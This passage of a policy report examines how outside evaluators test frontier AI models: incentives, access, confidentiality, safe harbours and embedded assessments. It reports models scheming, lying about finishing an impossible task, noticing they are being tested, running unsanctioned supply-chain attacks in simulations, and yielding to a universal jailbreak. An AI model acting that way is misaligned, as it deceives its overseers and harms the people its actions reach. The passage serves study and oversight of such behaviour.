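This is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%, for the strict evaluator and 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24), or 69%, for the lenient one.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all models that pass | 62% | 78% |
| Chance that a model is safe if it passes | 87% | 69% |
| Chance that a model is safe if it fails | 16% | 27% |

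An evaluator that passed every model would leave buyers at 60%, however distinguished its staff.

Companies benefit from strict evaluators only when somebody important to them, such as a large customer or a regulator, insists on high confidence. If the hospital will buy only a model that it thinks is at least 80% likely to be safe, it will turn down an untested model and one that has passed only a lenient evaluation. A company that goes to the strict evaluator has a 62% chance of winning the contract. If the hospital accepted 65%, the company would do better with the lenient evaluator, which passes 78% of models.

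Even then, each company is tempted to choose a lenient evaluator, because customers can rarely see how strict an evaluator is. If the hospital mistakes a lenient evaluator for a strict one, the company's chance of a sale rises from 62% to 78%. For a company that knows its model is unsafe, the chance rises from 20% to 60%. Once enough companies choose lenient evaluators, the hospital learns that a model that passes has only a 69% chance of being safe. It stops buying, and companies with safe models lose their sales too. A company that is sure its model is safe gains nothing from the lenient evaluator in this example, since both evaluators pass 90% of safe models. Choosing an evaluator known to be strict can therefore be a sign that a company is confident in its model.

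A company can also weaken a strict test by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it hires two strict evaluators whose errors are unrelated, and publishes only passes. An unsafe model will pass at least one of them 36% of the time, and a published pass then implies about an 80% chance that the model is safe. With three evaluators, the chance falls to 75%. An evaluator's right to publish a failure matters as well as the strictness of its test. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that METR's need for approval in the Sol evaluation was not unusual, and that the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but readers have to take this on trust.

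Readers can learn how strict an evaluator is from its record. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's deployed models to be very low but not negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside the report. METR later criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which showed readers that it was willing to disagree in public and makes its agreement worth more to Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute has also published unfavourable findings about OpenAI. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

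In practice, evaluators mostly report scores and rarely issue a pass or a fail. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concludes that the science is too young to certify that a system is safe. A score is informative to the extent that a more dangerous model would have scored differently. It is hard to know how often that would happen, because users can draw new abilities out of a model with better prompts, further training or software tools, and the institute's staff worry that future models might be manipulated into failing a test on purpose. Nobody has measured the real number that the 20% in the example stands for.

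### What outsiders have changed

Besides gaining credibility, companies hope that outside testers will find faults staff have missed or bring skills the company lacks. The testers' reports also give regulators a source of information other than the company. The British institute adds that evaluators within government can use secret information about threats. OpenAI says outside testing provides extra protection against "self-confirmation". Because companies have an interest in praising their outside testers, the changes they made in response to testing are better evidence of its value than what they say about it.

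In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the company cannot take it back, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. Its researchers did the harmful training themselves, a procedure called adversarial fine-tuning, and tested whether the resulting model reached "High" capability in areas such as biology or cyber attacks. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, calls for stronger safeguards at that level. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have run this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results.

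METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI reports that the outside reviewers' feedback led to changes in the final fine-tuning process, and says its paper and system card list what it adopted and explain why it didn't adopt the rest. This is a fairly clear case of outside skill improving a company's work, and readers can check part of it against the published documents. But OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether the changes altered its estimate of the danger. It also set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR calls that scope intentionally narrow. METR presumably had more room to criticise how the experiment was run than to question whether it was the right experiment.

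Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on scheming was closer to a partnership. A model schemes when it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments, while OpenAI did most of the training. Apollo also had limited access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then trained versions of both models to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about those rules before acting.

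The researchers tested the trained models in more than 180 environments that others had built separately from the training environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in a separate OpenAI test based on conversations like those of real users. The trained models had also become better at noticing that they were being tested. When the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's reasoning, it schemed more, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

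The study changed OpenAI's research more visibly than its products. It produced a training method and a set of tests, and OpenAI says its work on scheming led it to add two related research categories to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The study benefited from Apollo's skill, but because Apollo helped design the training and measure its effects, an outside check on the result would have to come from someone else.

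Apollo returned to checking OpenAI's models with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's finding that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo found no sign that the risk of catastrophe from scheming was substantially higher than with earlier models. It also warned that GPT-5.5 said it might be in a test more often than its predecessors did.

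The system card includes results from several other outside evaluators, and some are unflattering. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored above human experts on its tests of biological knowledge and refused to give practical help with dangerous requests. But it didn't test systematically whether users could bypass those refusals, and it concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long cyber attack scenarios, while GPT-5.4 solved 5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw no broad rise in dangerous biological ability compared with a version of GPT-5 that answers every request. SecureBio also supplied 350 unpublished virology questions for OpenAI's own tests. The median expert scored 22.1% on them, and every model OpenAI tested scored higher.

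These summaries include findings that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. But OpenAI chose the summaries, and the published text doesn't tie most of the results to any change in the model. The exception is the British institute's test of the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for cyber attacks. After six hours of work, its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that made the model answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted on its own. OpenAI reports that it then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't confirm that the updated safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

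OpenAI says that the final safeguards blocked every severe jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, but those attacks were already known, and the institute's experts would have looked for new ones. Anyone judging GPT-5.5 on launch day therefore knew that it had failed a strict evaluator's test and had OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Transformer's Shakeel Hashim described this as a company "grading its own homework". He allowed that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts, and that the updated safeguards might be sound, but objected that nobody outside the company could tell.

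### Tests that are not audits

Some evaluators have tried to correct the impression that they certify models. METR said it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered the work, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release.

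ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, had too little access to GPT-4 for an audit. OpenAI gave it several early versions of the model but no way to fine-tune them. ARC Evals never saw the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

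Later findings have reached the public, though usually with the company's approval, as with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Lucas Sato of METR listed what such a review removed from METR's GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

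Time also limits what a test can show. UK AISI estimates that a light, automated round of tests takes one to two weeks including the report, while a thorough one with expert attackers or experiments on human users can take several weeks. The institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI published the system card on 23 April. The versions SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to rerun the tests. The two weeks between the end of testing and publication may be plenty for a model that barely improves on the last one, but they leave little time to act on a bad result if the model is a large advance.

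### Whether evaluation mainly lends legitimacy

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction think this kind of testing does more harm than good. They argue that a test protects the public only if someone must act on a bad result, and companies usually decide for themselves whether to do so. Meanwhile, a company can tell customers and legislators that respected outsiders have examined its model. The campaigners also object that outsiders have to show a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show it is safe before going ahead. They add that the money and talent would do more good in campaigns for binding laws.

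METR's statement supports part of this argument. METR published it because people were confused about whether it was an auditor, so at least some readers were taking a limited test for a strict one. In the invented example, someone who mistakes an evaluation that no model could fail for a strict one raises their confidence from 60% to 87% without any evidence, which benefits the company. Also, few if any of the cases above show outsiders stopping anything. In OpenAI's accounts, outside work led to changes in an experiment, a line of research and a set of safeguards, but none reports that an outside finding delayed or prevented a release.

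An outside evaluation can give the public accurate information even if the evaluator has no power over the company, and people who want evaluators to have that power can use the information to argue for it. No law described in these accounts would have stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.5. Without the British institute's testing, OpenAI might have launched it with safeguards that experts could defeat in six hours. Hashim, who bases his case for stronger rules on the institute's findings, could not have written about the unverified fix.

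A second reply is that laws requiring tests need people who know how to run them. METR wrote that its top priority was the science of evaluation, and that it hoped governments, companies and other testers would use its methods. Legislators may also find it easier to require an existing test than one that has yet to be invented. This reply is weaker because it depends on the laws being passed, and outside testing could delay them by persuading legislators that the problem is under control. Neither side seems to have good evidence about which effect is larger.

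The legitimacy argument is strongest against a company that says outsiders tested its model but gives no details, and much weaker when the evaluator can publish what it found and what it could not check. Campaigners and evaluators disagree less about the burden of proof than they seem to, because an evaluator can think companies ought to prove their models safe and still prefer some testing to none as long as companies aren't required to do so.

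### Can rivals do the job?

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest AI start-ups, ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the models' external safety filters relaxed. They published the results on the same day in August. Rivals have much of what a good evaluator needs: expert staff, tested tools, money, and a commercial reason to find faults. Such testing might make the case for independent evaluators look weaker.

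*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested four OpenAI models alongside two of its own. A Claude-based program held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without information about which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some degree of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but the body of their report groups o4-mini with the models that did worse on many measures.

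OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided false statements but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

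Bayes' rule helps explain when a rival's opinion is worth having. Suppose 60% of models are safe, as before, and a hostile evaluator passes only 50% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. A pass then raises confidence that a model is safe to 94%, compared with 87% for the strict evaluator. A failure lowers confidence only to 44%, because the hostile evaluator fails many safe models. A competitor's praise is therefore unusually persuasive, although its criticism is easy to discount. For example, Anthropic's good opinion of o3 is worth more to OpenAI than the same opinion from a firm that OpenAI pays.

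The exercise was less hostile than this, though. Each company knew that the other would soon publish a report on its models, and the two exchanged results before release to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. Companies that expect to test each other again have reason to be polite. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on several of them. Bowman and colleagues said OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Anthropic's models. Both statements may be true, but neither company named a particular fault that it fixed because of the other's test.

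Access is the larger obstacle. The companies tested only models that were already on sale, and GPT-5 was released before the reports appeared. Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI had shared with Apollo for the scheming study. Companies seldom want to give a direct competitor an unreleased model or its hidden reasoning, since both could help the competitor catch up. Independent evaluators get such access, sometimes grudgingly, partly because they don't sell a competing model. They can also examine several companies in the same way. Both companies warned against exact comparisons between their models, because each had better access to its own models and knew them better. OpenAI also wanted more standard tools for running such tests, and said the American and British government institutes add particular value there.

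In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suggested a compromise in which every company runs all the tests that any company runs. This would give a more robust set of tests and make models easier to compare. He also doubted that the tests OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 would have caught a new alignment problem or a new dangerous ability. A shared set would help if rivals had thought of different dangers. Companies would still test their own models, so someone without a model to sell would have to check that they ran the tests properly and reported the bad results.

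## What outsiders can study without a company's permission

Anyone can buy access to most commercial AI models and study them. Several of the tests described so far needed more access, because they relied on an unreleased model or on private reasoning that the company could have withheld. Researchers without a company's permission can use only what companies sell or give away, and the questions they can answer depend on how much of the system they can reach.

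Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, a researcher sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, a researcher can see everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. Ordinary customers get black-box access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access to it.

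### From the chat window to the company's records

The public chat product is the cheapest place to start, and it is what most people use. A researcher can ask it medical questions and check the answers, or recruit volunteers and observe how they use it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the website version of GPT-5.4 Pro separately from the version OpenAI sells to programmers. The two can differ because a chat product adds hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the model. The company can change these at any time, and someone who gets an odd answer can't tell which part produced it. Charnock and colleagues add that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits may stop a researcher from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics.

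A paid programming interface, or API, lets a researcher's own software send thousands of questions with fixed settings and without most of the surrounding product. This is enough access for a study like the furniture test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings. The test measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three IKEA builds, and models' scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Researchers can use such a test to compare companies and track progress, but they can't tell from outside whether a model improved because of more computing, better data or a new design. They also learn little about the products that other firms build on the API. Those firms are responsible for their own safeguards, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many of them add any.

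Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. A company can offer it as a service while keeping the model on its own servers. Researchers can use fine-tuning to study how easily new training undoes a model's good behaviour, or how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI did this kind of study when it retrained its own gpt-oss model to be harmful. An outsider who uses a company's fine-tuning service can't see what changed inside the model. The company can also reject the training examples, and examples for a study of dangerous behaviour are likely to look alarming.

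Researchers can study a model without the company's involvement if they can download its weights. They can examine its internal computations, remove its safeguards and keep the same copy for years. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A company that saw a customer doing this might well have closed the account. But the weights don't show what data a model was trained on, so a researcher who has only the weights can't easily tell whether the model answered an exam question correctly by reasoning or because it had seen the question before.

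Tracing a model's false claims to the documents they came from requires the training data, which companies almost never release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did release the weights, data and training code for a national model that it trained on public supercomputers. Scientists can try to trace that model's false claims, but it is harder to say whether the results hold for a commercial model with secret data.

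Companies guard their usage records even more closely. NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's economists analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists. They also surveyed 251 people, who estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. Any university could have run the survey, but only OpenAI had the messages. Strauss and colleagues say outsiders also can't get incident reports, fine-tuning data or internal test results. Without usage records, an outsider can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often it does so across millions of conversations. Some collections of conversations are public, though Strauss and colleagues consider them old or too heavily aggregated. Companies may also withdraw access they have granted. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall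 that most social media companies gave researchers extensive data through APIs in the mid-2010s but now restrict it.

### Accounts, lawsuits and vanishing models

A researcher who buys access to a model also accepts the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) examined how these terms affected red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Companies claimed to support independent research but didn't make clear which tests would break their rules. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". That could deter researchers from testing how readily the product copies protected images.

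Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, reports that companies' rules barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers could apply to a company's access programme and perhaps get no reply, or go ahead and risk losing their accounts. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account may not want to take that risk.

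More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a summary of the proposal, describes a legal safe harbour, under which a company would protect researchers from liability if they followed established practice for disclosing flaws, and a technical one, under which it would not close their accounts.

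In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a firm that runs reward schemes for people who report software flaws. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives women worse legal advice, for instance, isn't looking for a security flaw.

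HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promise not to sue good-faith researchers and give them a limited exemption from terms that would interfere with their work. If someone else sues, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith. But the protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a bank couldn't authorise tests of an OpenAI model that runs its chatbot. The researcher must report the work to the company. The findings must also serve mainly to make the system or its users safer, which could exclude a study of misinformation, since most people harmed by misinformation never used the product. The statement doesn't explicitly promise to protect researchers' accounts, though the exemption from the terms might.

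OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of their own schemes. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network, commissions their work and may use some of them for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy on reporting flaws protects people whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and it asks them to coordinate the timing of any publication. These rules make sense for someone who has found a way to break into Anthropic's servers, but they fit poorly with a study that measures and publishes how often a model gives bad advice.

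Researchers can also lose access to the model itself. Once a company retires a version, outsiders can no longer check results obtained with it. Even before then, a paper that reports a result for "GPT-4" without naming the version is hard to check, because versions may perform differently. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126.0 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and the June 2023 version 121.8, though the margins of error overlap and the difference may be noise. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after its developer replaces it, so that others can repeat a test and companies can't publish only their best runs.

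### The gap in computing and staff

Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and a count by Epoch AI found none from universities, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The amount of computing that goes into training such models has been doubling roughly every five months. The US government's main scheme for sharing computing with researchers is the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. At that rate of doubling, the computing behind notable models would have grown by a factor of

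2^(30/5) = 64

over the same 30 months. A public scheme would have to grow just as fast merely to stop its users falling further behind.

The companies that release open-weight models also work with far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It puts GPT-5 at about 11 times that figure and xAI's Grok 4 at about 86 times, though it labels both estimates speculative. Funding is also uneven. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a comparison, now several years old, in which the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

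Differences in staff are harder to measure. Researchers have been moving from universities to companies, and salaries like those Anthropic pays its economists give them a reason to, but universities still publish a great deal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. It found 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 industry institutions, an average of about eight and nine papers each. Google and Microsoft published the most, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing. The shortage of computing seems to affect what universities study more than how much they publish. Few universities could repeat a company's training run to find out which step caused a fault, but many can test a finished model or study the inner workings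 of a small one.

### Models for selected users only

Until 2026, a paying customer could usually use the best model a company had announced. On 7 April Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to handpicked technology and cybersecurity companies because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted researchers and organisations. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in the magazine feature *Too dangerous to release* that she expected Mythos to be the first of a series.

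OpenAI gave selected cyber defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals and lets the two companies make money from those abilities.

Anthropic had a serious reason for caution. It claimed that Mythos had found critical faults in every widely used operating system and web browser, and that 99% of them were still unpatched. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies similar caution to AI models in general, proposing that access should narrow as a model's abilities and potential for harm grow. Simple teaching models could have open weights and anonymous users, more capable research models would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest. The paper also advises against locking down systems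 that pose little risk. The drawback for science is that someone would have to approve the people who check the most dangerous models, and that would most likely be the developer.

The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and found that it succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. A university team without an invitation could not have repeated the test. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* concluded from independent evaluations that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

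ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that even the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, and that according to Anthropic no organisation outside the United States did. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models until American authorities had tested them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

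A government can restrict access even when a company is willing to give it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an American executive order that envisages companies voluntarily giving the US government a preview of the most capable models before any other trusted partner. RUSI worries that decisions about access are increasingly being made outside open politics. These restrictions matter a great deal to anyone who studies hacking or biological weapons, but make little difference to someone who studies whether chatbots flatter their users.

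### How far open-weight models trail

Outsiders who can't use the strongest closed models can turn to open-weight ones, and several groups have measured how far behind these are. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find when closed models first reached it. Epoch AI has published several estimates, including Barry's estimate for cyber attacks, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British institute and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, each tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) counted the lag in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The CAISI rows in the table show the months between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the closed model CAISI judged similar.

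| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General | 4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Average | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber attacks | 4 |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Cyber attacks | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber attacks | 6–7 |
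| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 (177 days) |

The estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking, and on whether open-weight models are further behind at hacking than at other tasks. A single test can make an open model look better than it is. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are usually more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, because benchmarks miss some of the closed models' qualities.

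A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four to seven months old, but in the meantime Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that the AI Security Institute had seen. A researcher who tested GLM-5.2 in June would have learned roughly what closed models could do the previous winter, but almost nothing about Mythos.

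For slower research, the lag between closed and open-weight models matters less than it seems. Suppose a team starts work on an open-weight model on the day of its release and publishes nine months later. If the lag is four months, the paper describes abilities that closed models reached 13 months earlier. Using the newest closed model through an API would reduce that to nine. The extra four months seem acceptable in exchange for a model that nobody can change or withdraw during the study, but they matter much more to someone trying to warn the public about a new danger.

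### Free accounts and public computers

OpenAI's largest scheme for outside researchers began in July 2026. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI justified it by saying that the benefits of the best AI should not belong only to a few companies and well-funded laboratories. More than 13,000 teams applied for up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI chose the first 10,000 users by lottery. In November, OpenAI announced 50,000 more grants and a goal of up to 200,000 researchers in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. The scheme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science through 2027, according to Goel's *OpenAI to provide free ChatGPT access to researchers*.

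Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers in science, mathematics or engineering at an eligible academic institution, with a qualifying paper from the past three years. The July offer gave each team up to five accounts with the usage limits of ChatGPT Pro. Teams that win a November grant get three accounts for a year on Plus, a cheaper plan. OpenAI does not train its models on their data by default.

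Free ChatGPT access is useful to a chemist but much less useful to someone who studies AI. The scheme includes no API credits, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*, and large automated tests need them. The rules also seem to exclude independent non-profits and many social scientists, who are among the people most likely to study the effects of chatbots. The pilot gave OpenAI the 580,000 messages for its own study of how scientists work.

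Public computing is better suited to research on AI itself. A team with time on a public machine can run an open-weight model and examine its internals without permission from the company that made it. But the NAIRR pilot's 900 teams and educators are far fewer than OpenAI's 50,000 grants. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also questions whether shared computing will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether they know how to use it.

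### Which research needs consent

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. This is true of tests of unreleased models, which require negotiation, of tests of the restricted cyber versions, and of any study that needs a company's usage records or training data. If the company refuses access, outsiders cannot get it through skill or public money.

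Researchers can interview, survey and observe people who use AI without a company's permission. Studies that use a chat product or an API depend more on the company's tolerance than on its consent, since the company can close an account but rarely notices an ordinary study. The risk of losing an account is greatest for researchers who try to make a model do something forbidden, so safe harbour protections matter most to them.

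Studies of open-weight models are the most secure, because a company can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But it can decline to release the next one. Interconnects expected the Chinese companies behind many of these models to run short of money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. If new releases stopped, researchers could keep studying the models they already had, but they would learn less each year about the ones people were using. A publicly funded model like the Swiss one would not depend on any company's decision, though governments would have to keep paying for new versions.

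## Working inside a company by agreement

Outsiders who want to study an unreleased model or its training need an agreement with the company that owns it. Until 2026, such agreements mostly covered a few days or weeks of testing from outside. AI companies have since begun to accept embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company, on its systems, for a set period. The outsiders see much more, and the company worries more about the information they will take with them, so the two sides negotiate nearly every step.

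### One agreement, clause by clause

The fullest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which the non-profit issued in November 2026. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI runs on its models after their main training to catch deception, manipulation and similar faults, and will judge how good the tests are and what they miss. It will not yet study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI plans to cover that in a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

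OpenAI then approves Transluce's staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as it might screen any contractor. But the public couldn't easily tell a refusal on those grounds from a refusal to admit a known critic. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which reprints a Reuters report, describes two further measures that AI companies and evaluators have discussed. Company staff would watch embedded teams, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. The second rule would be a heavy restriction in a field of a few dozen organisations.

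Under the agreement, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough. They may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

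Transluce does the analysis on OpenAI's premises, using OpenAI's devices and computing, though it may bring some of its own tools and tests. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Working on the company's machines protects its secrets but weakens the science somewhat, because Transluce presumably cannot return to the raw material to check a doubtful result after the six weeks end.

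Transluce has editorial control of its report but must show it to OpenAI before release. OpenAI's earlier contracts for testing models before release gave the company much more power. In the excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, evaluators may use their own results for non-commercial research only if they submit the work first and OpenAI approves it in writing. They also need advance written permission to disclose confidential information, which includes whatever they learn about OpenAI's business and techniques, the work they produce for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement itself.

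The terms for unreleased models are also strict. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the evaluator wants to publish, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. Read literally, this means that results from an early checkpoint stay confidential even after the finished model goes on sale, as do results from a model that OpenAI abandons. A more generous excerpt allows non-commercial publication of results from versions that anyone can use, and ends the confidentiality duty after two years for everything except trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

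The company's review can also correct a report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers can therefore see what the exchange changed. They can also see that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk because of other evidence that Anthropic's report had not used.

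The right to redact a report gives a company less control than the right to approve it, because the company cannot block publication by staying silent. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, even if that is where it finds the most worrying behaviour.

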